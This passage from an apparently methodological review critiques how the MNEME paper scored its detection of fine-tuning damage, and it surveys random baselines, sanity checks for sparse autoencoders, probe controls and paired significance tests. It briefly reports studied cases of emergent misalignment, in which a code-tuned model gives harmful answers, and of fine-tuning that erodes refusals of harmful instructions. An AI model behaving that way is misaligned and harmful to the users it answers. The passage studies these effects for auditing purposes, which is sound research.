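2. They measure how strong each feature is in each model. In the unlearning tests, they compare the lengths of the two vectors that the crosscoder uses to rebuild the feature's contribution to each model. In the emergent misalignment test, they use latent scaling, which looks for the multiplier β that minimises ‖h − ĥ₋ⱼ − βdⱼ‖². Here h is the model's activation, ĥ₋ⱼ is the crosscoder's reconstruction without feature j, and dⱼ is the feature's direction. If β is larger after fine-tuning, the feature has grown stronger.
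3. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, looks at the texts that activate a feature most and describes what they have in common, such as terms related to chemistry.
4. A language model shortens the description to a label of one or two words, and the researchers match each label to the closest exam subject by meaning. They do this only after all the labels are final, so the exam's list of subjects cannot influence them.

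Kassem and colleagues do not state how many changed features a subject needs before it counts as affected. MMLU has only 57 subjects, so if a single weakened feature were enough, a dictionary of this size could flag nearly all of them.

### The scenarios and the baselines

In the first scenario, unlearning, the researchers removed hazardous knowledge from three models. The knowledge was the kind covered by WMDP, a set of questions on biological, chemical and computer security. MNEME then had to identify the MMLU subjects on which the models got worse.

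The second is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code starts giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers used a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, which gave harmful answers to about 4.7% of the test prompts. They scored MNEME on the subjects of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and on features related to harmful behaviour.

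The third scenario uses two fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat. One was trained on ten examples that encourage absolute obedience but contain nothing openly toxic, and the other on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. Earlier research had found that either kind of training can make a model more likely to follow harmful instructions.

Kassem and colleagues knew of no earlier method for this problem, so they built their own baselines. The random baseline flags each category independently with a fixed probability. They do not state that probability, but judging by the scores, it is probably one half. For the naive baseline, GPT-4o picks the categories it associates with the topic of the fine-tuning. The oracle uses the labels to select the best answers.

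The table gives the accuracies for the unlearning tests and the two Llama-2 models, with F1 in brackets where the paper reports it.

| Test | MNEME | Random | Naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning, Llama-3.2-3B | 96% | 47% | 47% |
| Unlearning, Zephyr-7B | 88% in the chart, 98% in the text | 47% | 41% |
| Unlearning, Llama-3-8B | 92% | 47% | 45% |
| Obedience training | 82.2% (90.2%) | 48.7% (65.3%) | 37.1% (54.2%) |
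| Benign fine-tuning | 92.9% (96.3%) | 49.9% (66.5%) | 94.1% (96.9%) |

The two scores given for Zephyr-7B, 98% and 88%, cannot both be right. The 98% is more likely, because Kassem and colleagues comment on a slight drop in performance for the largest model, Llama-3-8B, which scored 92%. That is the lowest of the three scores only if Zephyr-7B scored 98%.

For emergent misalignment, the paper reports four measures on each test, all in percent.

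| | MMLU-Pro: accuracy | F1 | Precision | Recall | Harmful features: accuracy | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.0 | 67.0 | 100 | 50.0 | 49.7 | 66.1 | 49.7 | 100 |
| Naive | 46.2 | 63.2 | 100 | 46.2 | 27.9 | 43.6 | 100 | 27.9 |
| MNEME | 92.2 | 74.0 | 91.5 | 63.0 | 68.2 | 81.1 | 100 | 68.2 |
| Oracle | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

### An accuracy that is really recall

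In the conference version of the paper, Kassem and colleagues define accuracy in the unlearning tests as

accuracy = |truly degraded ∩ flagged by MNEME| / |truly degraded|

This is the usual definition of recall, and their formula for MMLU-Pro has the same form. In an earlier version, they reported the same scores but described accuracy only in words, so they wrote the formulas after they had the results.

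By this definition, the detection method in the example audit would have an accuracy of 67% instead of 92%. As on a positives-only set, false flags do not lower the score, so a longer list can only raise it or leave it unchanged.

This probably explains why the naive baseline looks so weak. GPT-4o did worse than the coin in five of the seven comparisons and tied with it in one. GPT-4o can presumably pick out subjects that depend on biology at least as well as chance, but it probably named only a few that seemed related, while the coin flagged about half of the list. In the example audit, the naive guess and the fair coin also have similar recall, but the guess uses only ten flags and the coin about 25.

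Randomly flagging 96% of all subjects would find 96% of the degraded ones on average. MNEME's result on Llama-3.2-3B is therefore evidence of detection only if MNEME left most of the healthy subjects unflagged, but Kassem and colleagues report neither precision nor a false positive rate for the unlearning tests. The paper's text describes a chart of observed losses in MMLU performance against MNEME's predictions, which might have shown the false flags, but the published chart has only a bar for each accuracy.

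On all three models, MNEME found about twice as many of the degraded subjects as either baseline did, which would be an excellent result if its lists of flagged subjects were short. A developer who retested the flagged subjects would have missed very little damage, assuming the labels are correct, though some rest on a drop of only three questions.

### The MMLU-Pro scores do not fit one test

The random baseline has a precision of 100% on MMLU-Pro. On average, the precision of random guessing equals the share of items that are positive, so it can average 100% only if every item is positive.

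The naive baseline's scores are also evidence that the test set contained no healthy categories. Its precision is 100%, so GPT-4o raised no false flags, and its accuracy and recall are both 46.2%. Any healthy categories would have been correctly left unflagged, which would have raised accuracy above recall. The F1 of 63.2% also fits the formula for a positives-only set, 2R/(1 + R), where R is recall.

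MNEME's row does not fit that pattern. Its precision is 91.5%, so it flagged some items wrongly, which is possible only if some items were healthy. Its accuracy is also 29 points above its recall.

If all of MNEME's scores come from one confusion matrix, the prevalence of damaged items is about 18%, as in the example audit. For every 100 damaged items, MNEME finds 63 and misses 37. At a precision of 91.5%, the 63 correct flags come with about six false ones, for a total of about 43 errors. An accuracy of 92.2% means that 7.8% of all items are misclassified, so the 43 errors belong to a set of about 550 items, 100 of which are damaged.

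At that prevalence, a fair coin would have a precision of 18% and an F1 of about 27%, but the paper gives 100% and 67% for its random baseline. The random and MNEME rows therefore do not appear to describe the same test set.

The table shows what each answer would score under three readings. The first follows the paper's formula and treats the accuracy column as recall. The second accepts the recall column as reported and assumes there were no healthy categories. The third assumes ordinary accuracy and a prevalence of 18%, and keeps GPT-4o's reported precision and recall.

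| Reading | MNEME | Naive | Fair coin | Flag-none rule | Flag-all rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy column is recall | 92% | 46% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Recall column, no healthy categories | 63% | 46% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary accuracy, 18% damaged | 92% | 90% | 50% | 82% | 18% |

MNEME beats the naive guess by 46 points under the first reading, 17 under the second and only 2 under the third. The third reading is still the most favourable to MNEME as a detector. Under it, a precision of 91.5% would be five times the prevalence, and MNEME would close 57% of the gap between flagging nothing and the oracle. The naive guess would close 46% of that gap without examining the model.

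#### Too few categories

MMLU-Pro's 14 subject categories are too few to produce MNEME's scores. At a prevalence of 18%, two or three categories would be damaged, and with so few, recall could not be 63%. An accuracy that rounds to 92.2% requires at least 51 items, with 47 judged correctly.

The naive score fits a small number of categories, since 6/13 is 46.2%. If 13 of the 14 categories got worse and MNEME flagged 12 of those 13, its recall would be 92.3%, a tenth of a point above the accuracy in the table. That would support the first reading, in which the accuracy column follows the paper's formula. MNEME's other three scores would then have to come from a different calculation, perhaps one that counted features instead of categories. This is a guess from two percentages, but if it is right, flagging all 14 categories would have scored 100%.

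MNEME's row also contains a small discrepancy. A precision of 91.5% and a recall of 63.0% give an F1 of 74.6%, but the table lists 74.0%. Rounding to one decimal place cannot explain the difference. However, the recall and F1 both end in zero, so they may have been rounded to whole numbers. A recall of 62.6%, for example, would give an F1 of 74.3%, and these would round to 63% and 74%.

### The test on harmful features

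An exam like MMLU-Pro can detect lost knowledge but not a new tendency to give malicious advice, so Kassem and colleagues added a test of the features themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another language model, judged from each feature's description whether it matched any of the misaligned model's prompts or answers. Separately, the researchers used latent scaling to find the features that had grown stronger, then measured how much these overlapped with the features Gemini had matched.

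MNEME's accuracy and recall are both 68.2% here, its precision is 100%, and its F1 of 81.1% matches the formula for a test set with only positives. The most natural interpretation is that the items were the features Gemini had matched to harmful behaviour, and 68.2% of them had grown stronger after fine-tuning.

We can't tell whether that is a high share, because the paper does not report how many of the unrelated features also grew stronger. If 10% did, the fine-tuning clearly strengthened harmful features more often than unrelated ones, and MNEME detected this. Harmful features were no different from the rest if the figure was 68%. A fair coin cannot replace this comparison, because it scores about 50% whatever happened inside the model.

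The items also seem to come from MNEME's own dictionary. If so, a harmful behaviour for which the crosscoder learned no feature could not count as a miss. MNEME still missed almost a third of the items, so Kassem and colleagues are generous in calling its 68.2% "near-oracle accuracy".

#### A recall of 100% for a coin

The random baseline in this test has a precision of 49.7% and a recall of 100%. Flagging about half of the items by coin flip would find all the positives only with extraordinary luck on a very short list.

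The simplest explanation is that someone swapped the two numbers. With a precision of 100% and a recall of 49.7%, the row would match the random row for MMLU-Pro. It would also match the text, where Kassem and colleagues write that the random baseline has low recall.

The printed row nearly matches the flag-all rule on a set where 49.7% of the items are positive, but that rule would have an F1 of 66.4%, and the paper gives 66.1%. Averaging over many runs of a coin flip could produce the lower value, because an unlucky run lowers F1 more than an equally lucky one raises it. With about 50 positive items, the average F1 would be almost exactly 66.1%. The random baseline for obedience training is also slightly low, with an F1 of 65.3% where the formula gives 65.5%. The other rows are also hard to reconcile with a half-positive set, where GPT-4o's accuracy would be about 64% instead of 27.9%.

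### The guess that beat MNEME

The naive guess beat MNEME only on benign fine-tuning, with 94.1% accuracy against 92.9%. Kassem and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o probably inferred that ordinary instruction training can erase safety behaviour through catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. They add that MNEME achieved a comparable result without such reasoning.

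GPT-4o may also have learned the answer in training. A 2023 paper by Qi and colleagues found that benign fine-tuning weakens safety, and it is old enough to have been in GPT-4o's training data. But the same paper also reported the effect of obedience training, where GPT-4o scored only 37.1%.

GPT-4o may also have outscored MNEME without any insight into forgetting, because the test set may have contained only positives. All six pairs of accuracy and F1 scores in this scenario fit the positives-only formula to within about 0.2 points, and Kassem and colleagues report 100% precision for MNEME under obedience training. On a positives-only set, GPT-4o would have won by flagging 94.1% of the items while MNEME flagged 92.9%, and a guesser that flagged every item would have beaten both.

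The two explanations could both be true. GPT-4o may have flagged so much because it inferred that a loss of safety affects many kinds of request. But a test that contains only positives can't show whether a guesser's long list is based on the problem or is what it produces every time. Adding harmless features to the test would show this, since a guesser that based its list on the problem would leave most of them unflagged.

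The lead is also so small that the result is better described as a tie. The smallest set that could give both percentages has 85 items, of which GPT-4o would have found 80 and MNEME 79. If the two made their mistakes independently, a lead of 1.2 points would need about 3,400 items to reach two standard errors.

The tie means that a score of 92.9% on this test is no evidence that examining the activations was necessary. Readers know this only because Kassem and colleagues ran a baseline that could beat their method and published the result when it did. If they had compared MNEME only with the random baseline, they could have reported a lead of 43 points.

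The results differ for obedience training, where MNEME found 82.2% of the positives and GPT-4o found 37.1%. The ten training examples contain nothing openly toxic, so the positives are harder to guess from the topic, and a method that reads activations should have an advantage. The 45-point lead is what one would expect if MNEME had detected the change, but MNEME could also have gained it by flagging more items.

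### Innocent explanations

Contradictory rows do not show that anyone did anything wrong. Three ordinary causes could explain most of them.

One possible explanation is averaging. Researchers who run a test several times can average the scores of the runs, or add up the counts and compute one score from the totals. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) shows that the two methods give different results for measures that are not linear in the counts. In its five-part example, the differences in accuracy, recall and F1 were very small. Averaging could therefore account for the 0.6 points missing from MNEME's F1 on MMLU-Pro. It could not account for the coin's precision of 100%, because the average can only be 100% if every run reaches 100%.

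Another possible explanation is that the rows use different units. The researchers may have scored the baselines on a list of damaged categories but calculated some of MNEME's scores from its features, which far outnumber the categories. That would explain how one row can have false flags while the others have none, and how MNEME's accuracy can have a value that is impossible with 14 categories. Each score might be correct for the unit it uses, but the rows would not be comparable.

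The third is misprints, and the paper has several. Besides the two scores for Zephyr-7B and the probable swap in the random row, one chart labels Llama-3.2-3B as Llama-3.3-3B. The introduction gives MNEME's accuracy as up to 95% on unlearning, 85% on benign fine-tuning and 50% on emergent misalignment, but the results sections give up to 96% or 98%, 92.9%, and 68.2% or 92.2%, respectively. The introduction's numbers may come from an older round of experiments.

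The software *mlscorecheck* (2023) does checks of this kind. Given a description of an experiment, it tests whether the experiment could have produced the reported scores, allowing for rounding. For scores calculated directly from a confusion matrix, it searches all possible matrices. A full check of MNEME would require the number of damaged and healthy items in each test, which the paper does not give. Its appendix on MMLU lists only the ten largest drops for two of the three models.

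### What would settle the question

For the exams, a table with one row per category (14 for MMLU-Pro) would be enough for readers to fill in the confusion matrices and see how many healthy categories each method flagged. Each row would give the category's score before and after fine-tuning, its label, and whether MNEME, GPT-4o and the coin flagged it. For the harmful features, the missing number is the share of unrelated features that grew stronger.

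The paper links to a code repository, which would be a natural place to publish these lists. As of February 2026, the conference's online record listed no correction or revised version. The contradictions predate the conference, since the earlier version of the paper has the same rows.

Later work by three of the four MNEME authors gives some independent support for part of the result. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of crosscoder on ten model organisms. It counted a method as successful if it found a feature that changed the model's behaviour when added to or subtracted from the activations. The kind of crosscoder that MNEME uses succeeded on only four of the ten, but these included all three emergently misaligned Qwen models, which belong to the same family as the model in the MNEME study. MNEME's crosscoder therefore plausibly captured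 a real change in that model too, although its score does not establish this.

The later paper has a similar gap in its scoring. It reports a false positive rate of 0% for the new method, but it defines a false positive as a model organism in which a method found nothing, which is normally called a miss. All ten organisms had a real change to find, so they could not show whether a method reports changes that are not there.

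The researchers ran one such test separately, applying the new method to two identical copies of Llama-3.1-8B. They measured each feature's relative strength on a scale where 0.5 means equal strength in both copies. Values ranged from 0.492 to 0.506, and no feature passed their other checks. The result is reassuring, but the test was easy because identical models process the same text identically. A harder test, for this method or for MNEME, would use a model whose fine-tuning changed its activations without making it worse at any subject, so that every flag would be false.

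## Does beating random guesses show that a method reads the model?

A random Bernoulli baseline replaces only the final flags, so any earlier step could explain why a method beats it. MNEME, for example, depends on a large body of text, a trained dictionary and a language model that names the features. Any of these could favour the right categories even if the features contained no information about the damage. Other methods train a classifier, which may learn to do the task on its own.

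To check for this, researchers rerun a method with one part randomised and the rest unchanged. Suppose the auditor in the example replaces the features that changed most with the same number of random ones. The same language model names them, and the auditor again takes seven flags. Over many repeats, three of the seven flags are correct on average.

| Source of the seven flags | Correct flags | Accuracy |
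|---|---|---|
| Random draw of categories | 1.26 | 73% |
| Method with random features | 3 | 80% |
| Detection method | 6 | 92% |

The method beats the random draw by 19 points, but 7 of those points remain when the features are random. Those 7 points might come from text with a lot of biology in it, which would give many features biological names regardless of the fine-tuning. Only the other 12 points depend on which features the method picked.

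Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested probes by training them on random labels. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, tested 16 popular methods that highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. They drew simple shapes on noisy backgrounds so that they knew which pixels mattered. They then compared the methods with random scores and with edge-detection filters that never use the classifier. The methods often failed to do significantly better. When the shapes could appear anywhere and neighbouring background pixels were correlated, a simple edge detector beat nearly all of them. But an edge detector is much stronger than chance because it uses the image. Clark and colleagues also caution that the shapes in that test stood out unusually well. Losing to the filter therefore doesn't prove that a method ignored the classifier.

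### Random features

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder determines how active each feature is on a given text, and the decoder gives each feature a direction in the space of activations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) held one part at or near random values and trained the rest as usual. The table gives results for one type of autoencoder on a middle layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B.

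| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Concept probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept near random values | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the autoencoder reproduces. Concept probing measures how accurately a single feature identifies a concept, such as positive sentiment. Guessing scores 0.50, and an autoencoder with feature directions fixed at random beat that by 87% as much as the trained autoencoder did. The dictionary had 73,728 features, so some matched a concept by chance, and the test uses the best match.

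A language model that read a feature's description could also predict which texts would activate the feature, with an accuracy of 0.90 for the trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the one with near-random directions. An auditor who checked only whether the features had sensible descriptions would see little difference between the two autoencoders.

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that their baselines "match" trained autoencoders. Their main comparison uses whichever baseline did best on each measure. They also ran 30 significance tests per measure, covering two models and several designs. The trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 tests for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for causal editing. With only three training runs per design, each test could easily miss a small difference.

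Some of the ties between random and trained dictionaries in causal editing mean little. The score averages two success rates, one for changing a chosen fact, such as which country Paris is in, and one for leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, one random dictionary explained none of the variation in activations and still scored 0.485, while the trained ones scored about 0.53. Neither kind could edit facts there, so the small gap doesn't show that random features are as good as trained ones.

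#### How random the near-random directions are

The best evidence for a tie in causal editing is the score of 0.728 for directions kept near their random starting values. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Korznikov and colleagues calculate a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that any such direction could exactly match a given true feature.

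A direction can still partly match a true feature. It can have a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and 0.6 with the feature, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so this baseline can learn a lot.

Korznikov and colleagues also tried a limit of 0.95, which caps the similarity with a true feature at about 0.31. Causal editing fell to 0.681, still far above the 0.554 for directions that could not move, so even a small learned component seems to help a lot with editing. Probing fell only to 0.637, and the directions that could not move scored higher, so the probing score is much weaker evidence of learning.

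Defenders of sparse autoencoders could also reply that features may carry meaning in groups. Korznikov and colleagues partly tested this by using the five best features for each concept. The best random version then scored 3% to 8% lower than the trained autoencoder, depending on the model and design. The researchers add that people label and adjust features one at a time, so meaning found only in groups would be of limited use.

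All these baselines also receive the trained model's real activations and still train some of their parts, so they do read the model. Their scores show only that a dictionary can do well without having found the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current tests, not a judgment of sparse autoencoders. They did not test crosscoders, the kind of dictionary that MNEME uses, and do not claim that crosscoders would show the same gaps.

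#### Random choices from a trained dictionary

Researchers can also keep the dictionary unchanged and pick features from it at random. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, used this baseline with two Gemma 3 models on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They selected features that predicted wrong answers, filtering out those that seemed to track the answer's letter, the prompt's format or the topic. They then changed one feature at a time and measured the effect on the margin, the gap between the model's scores for the correct answer and the strongest wrong one.

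For comparison, they made the same changes to random features that were active on the test questions. This requirement matters because most features are inactive on any given text. Setting an inactive feature to zero does nothing, so almost any selected feature would beat it.

| Place and outcome | Selected features | Random active features |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options: average size of the change in margin | 0.187 | 0.146 |
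| Question and options: wrong answers corrected | 0.189% | 0.058% |
| Last token of the prompt: average size of the change in margin | 0.154 | 0.237 |

The confidence intervals for all three differences exclude zero. In the question and options, the selected features had a larger effect than random ones, but the random features still had 78% of that effect. At the last token, the random features had the larger effect. If a paper reported only that changing its selected features changed the model's answers, that result would not be evidence that it had selected the right features.

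The higher correction rate is less impressive than it looks, because changing the selected features in the question and options turned 35 wrong answers into right ones but also turned 36 right answers into wrong ones. The features apparently influence the answer without reliably making it correct.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues did not exactly match the random features to the selected ones on how often they were active or how large a change they received. After adjusting for the size of the change and its context, they still found that selected features affected the margin more than random ones in the options, but they found no clear difference in the question or in both together.

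They also adapted HalluSAE, an earlier method that uses sparse features to predict when a model will be wrong. Its average AUROC was 0.775, far above the 0.5 for guessing. The same kind of classifier scored 0.761 with random active features. Nearly all of HalluSAE's lead over guessing therefore came from having many features and a trained classifier, and very little came from its choice of features.

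HalluSAE's features had a much larger effect on the margin at the last token, 1.76 compared with 0.237 for random features. But their median activation frequency was 58%, compared with about 0.13% for the random features. The researchers matched the number of features tested but not their activation frequency, so some of the difference may reflect how often the features activate.

### Random weights

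An accurate description of a feature may tell us more about the text than about the model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by replacing the weights of language models with random noise of the same average and spread. They trained sparse autoencoders on the original and randomised versions of models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They then had a language model describe each feature, and scored each description by how well a language model could use it to pick out the words that activated the feature.

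The trained and randomised versions of the largest model had similar scores. The gap was wider for the smallest model. Scores fell to about chance only in a separate control, in which the researchers kept the trained weights but gave every word a new random vector each time it appeared.

That control helps explain the result. A network with random weights still receives the text and represents each word consistently, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "molecule" in a model that has learned nothing about molecules. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoder may describe such a network correctly. If so, the random network is a demanding control, because it preserves the structure of language and removes only what training added.

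A different measure did distinguish trained models from randomised ones. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread across different words. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract ideas. In randomised models, most features stayed tied to one or a few words. Heap and colleagues also mention earlier tests on chess models and one-layer language models in which trained weights gave clearly better results, so trained and randomised models don't always score similarly.

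When a feature is named "chemistry", an auditor learns that something in the dictionary responds to chemistry text. The name alone is no evidence that the model uses the feature to answer chemistry questions, or that removing it would cause damage.

### Random training labels

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may succeed because it is good at learning. Hewitt and Liang designed a control task to test for this. They trained probes to identify a word's part of speech from a language model's activations. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe could then succeed only by recognising words and memorising their labels.

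They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The neural network is only slightly more accurate on the real labels than on meaningless ones, so its high accuracy is weak evidence that the activations represent grammar.

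The control can also change which layer of a model looks best. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on the first layer than on the second, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because individual words are easier to recognise there.

Critics object that the control task differs too much from the real one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control task, so pure memorisation is the best strategy there. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that activations cannot help with random labels. Its probe reached 74.48% on them. By that measure it would be the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.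 Activations contain a lot of information about the word the model has just read, which a probe can use for either task.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, which accounts for both the probe's accuracy and how hard the labels are to extract. The paper argues that this avoids having to tune each probe until it is selective. Researchers still use control tasks, and Barez and colleagues include them in their review as a baseline for probes.

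A control is more useful when it preserves the shortcut that researchers are worried about. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on real labels shuffled among states from the same position. All 50 real probes did better than their controls, with average AUROC leads of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another, which position alone cannot explain.

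### Model pairs with nothing to find

A model-diffing method also needs tests on pairs of models with no difference to find. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem and colleagues found relevant features in all ten of their fine-tuned models, a recall of 100% (95% confidence interval 69% to 100%). All ten had a real change to find, so they can't be used to estimate a false positive rate.

The paper does report some false positives among individual features. For each fine-tuned model, the method selects the three features whose vectors differ most in relative length between the two versions of the model. In most settings, only the top-ranked feature affected the model's behaviour when the researchers added or subtracted it. This check therefore removed many of the 30 candidates as false positives.

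The test on two identical copies of Llama-3.1-8B adds one true negative. But with no false alarms in one pair, the 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate runs from 0% to 97.5%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10% would take 29 such pairs without a false alarm.

A test with more identical pairs would still be easy to pass. Real fine-tuning changes many activations at once, including some that affect only the tone or length of replies. A method that reported damage whenever anything changed would be right on every identical pair, but would wrongly report damage after a harmless fine-tune.

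In the example audit, the developer could fine-tune the original model on ordinary text for as many steps as the real run and confirm with long exams that the model got no worse in any of the 50 categories. The correct answer would then be an empty list. If the method still flagged seven categories, it would be responding to fine-tuning in general, and its six correct flags in the real audit would be much less convincing.

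Whether a harmless fine-tune counts as a negative depends on what the method claims to find. If a method claims to find damage, every flag on a harmless fine-tune is a false positive. Delta-Crosscoder looks for any change that fine-tuning caused, so a feature for a new tone of voice would be a correct finding. A fairer null might be two models fine-tuned on the same data in different random orders, because their weights differ but they have learned much the same things.

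The crosscoder's training data needs its own control. By default, Kassem and colleagues train the crosscoder on text that includes the fine-tuning data, when it is available. That data could help the crosscoder learn a feature for risky financial advice even if fine-tuning had barely changed the model. They report that leaving the data out did not qualitatively change their results, which is reassuring. But the null test did not cover this risk, because the identical Llama models had no fine-tuning data to include. A stricter test would include the financial text in the crosscoder's training data but compare two models that were never fine-tuned on it. If the method still selected a finance feature and reported a change, the text would be the likely cause.

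## Which baseline answers which claim, and how large must the lead be?

The claim that a method beats random guessing needs a different comparison from the claim that it read something useful in the model. A researcher can report a large lead over random guessing and leave readers to assume the second claim.

| Claim | Fair comparison | What a win supports | What a tie or loss means |
|---|---|---|---|
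| Better than chance | Random draw with the same number of flags | The flags are related to the labels, for whatever reason | No evidence that the flags are more than luck |
| Better than a constant answer | Flag-all and flag-none | On this measure and at this prevalence, the method beats giving one answer every time | A constant answer scores as well on this measure, but the method may still be useful for screening |
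| The internals helped | Strongest guess made without the internals | The method used information that this guesser lacked or failed to use | No evidence that anyone needed to open the model |
| Near the limit | Oracle that works under the method's own restrictions | Little room for improvement under those restrictions | Room for improvement, though perhaps only for someone who has the labels |

The detection method in the example audit easily beats chance. Seven random flags would do as well only about once in 29,000 draws, but this isn't evidence for or against the other three claims.

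A loss to one baseline doesn't cancel a win over another. The broad screening, which flagged all nine damaged categories and nine healthy ones, ties with the empty list on accuracy. But 18 random flags would include all nine damaged categories only about once in 52,000 draws, so the screening clearly did better than chance.

A method that loses to a naive guess may also have failed to use information that the activations contain, so the loss is evidence against that method, not against examining model internals in general.

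### A paired test

The method and the ten-flag naive guess were scored on the same 50 categories, and the method got five more right. Suppose their answers compare as follows.

| | Guess right | Guess wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Method right | 39 | 7 |
| Method wrong | 2 | 2 |

McNemar's test uses only the nine disagreements, because the 41 categories on which both were right or both were wrong cannot show which is better. If the two were equally accurate, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 7 to 2, in either direction, would then be 2 × (1 + 9 + 36)/512, or 0.18. This is well above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the ten-point lead could easily be luck.

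One category can change the conclusion. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates the test with nine disagreements that split 8 to 1, giving a p-value of 0.04.

A lead of exactly five categories can never give a p-value as low as 0.05 on this test, because even if the method won five disagreements and lost none, the p-value would be 0.06. The method also leads the empty list by five categories, with six true positives against one false positive, for a p-value of 0.125.

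Checking which kinds of categories the method and the guess disagree on shows where the lead comes from. Suppose the method's seven wins were two damaged categories that the guess missed and five healthy ones that the guess wrongly flagged. The guess's two wins were one damaged category that the method missed and the method's one false flag. Most of the lead then comes from avoiding false alarms. On damaged categories, the method wins 2 to 1, which is no evidence of a difference in finding damage.

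#### Exact or mid-p

Comparing the two accuracies as if they came from separate samples ignores the pairing. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends McNemar's test instead, citing work by Dietterich. Researchers often use the exact version of the test, as above, when there are few disagreements. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), for example, uses it when there are fewer than 25.

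Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) argue in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* that the exact test is too cautious. They calculated that, with 35 to 60 pairs and a 5% limit on false positives, the test would give a false positive only 2.1% of the time on average when there was no real difference. It therefore also misses real differences that it could detect within that limit. They prefer the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided p-value. Its false positive rate averaged 3.7% and did not exceed 5% in any of 9,595 scenarios.

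For the 7 to 2 split, the mid-p value is 0.18 − 0.07, or 0.11. This is lower than the exact test's 0.18, but the lead over the guess is still unproven. An auditor should choose between the two tests before seeing the results.

#### What a small audit can detect

A p-value of 0.11 or 0.18 doesn't show that the method and the guess are equally good. To support that claim, an auditor would have to decide beforehand what size of difference is negligible, then show that the true difference is probably smaller. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests of this kind.

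An audit of 50 categories is also too small to detect a modest lead reliably. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the smallest difference that a paired test will detect 80% of the time:

smallest detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(v/n)

Here n is the number of items and v is the variance of the difference between the two scores on one item. In the example audit, the two scores disagree on 18% of categories and differ by 10 points on average, so v is 0.18 − 0.10², or 0.17. The smallest detectable difference is about 16 points. A true lead of 10 points would pass the test less than half the time.

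An auditor would need about 130 categories to detect a ten-point lead reliably, if the rate of disagreement stayed the same. MMLU has only 57 subjects, so an auditor who relies on it would have to combine several fine-tuning runs.

### How wide the intervals are

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Using one in an audit treats the 50 categories as a sample of all those the auditor might have tested. A developer who cares only about these 50 can use the 92% without an interval, though errors in the labels could still make it wrong.

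The textbook 95% interval for a proportion extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured value. For 46 correct out of 50, it runs from 84.5% to 99.5%. A method that got all 50 right would have an interval of zero width, as if its accuracy were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that such intervals are too narrow on small tests. With 100 questions, intervals meant to capture the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time.

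They recommend either Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is pulled towards 50% and can't go above 100%. The Wilson interval is 81% to 97% for the detection method and 69% to 90% for the naive guess. The two intervals overlap, but overlap is a poor test of the lead because it ignores the pairing.

Precision and recall are much less certain than accuracy because they depend on fewer items. The method's precision of 86% comes from seven flags and has a Wilson interval of 49% to 97%. Its recall of 67% comes from nine damaged categories and has an interval of 35% to 88%. The Wilson formula doesn't apply to F1, which isn't a simple proportion, but the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues suggest gives an interval of 0.43 to 0.88.

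#### Resampling

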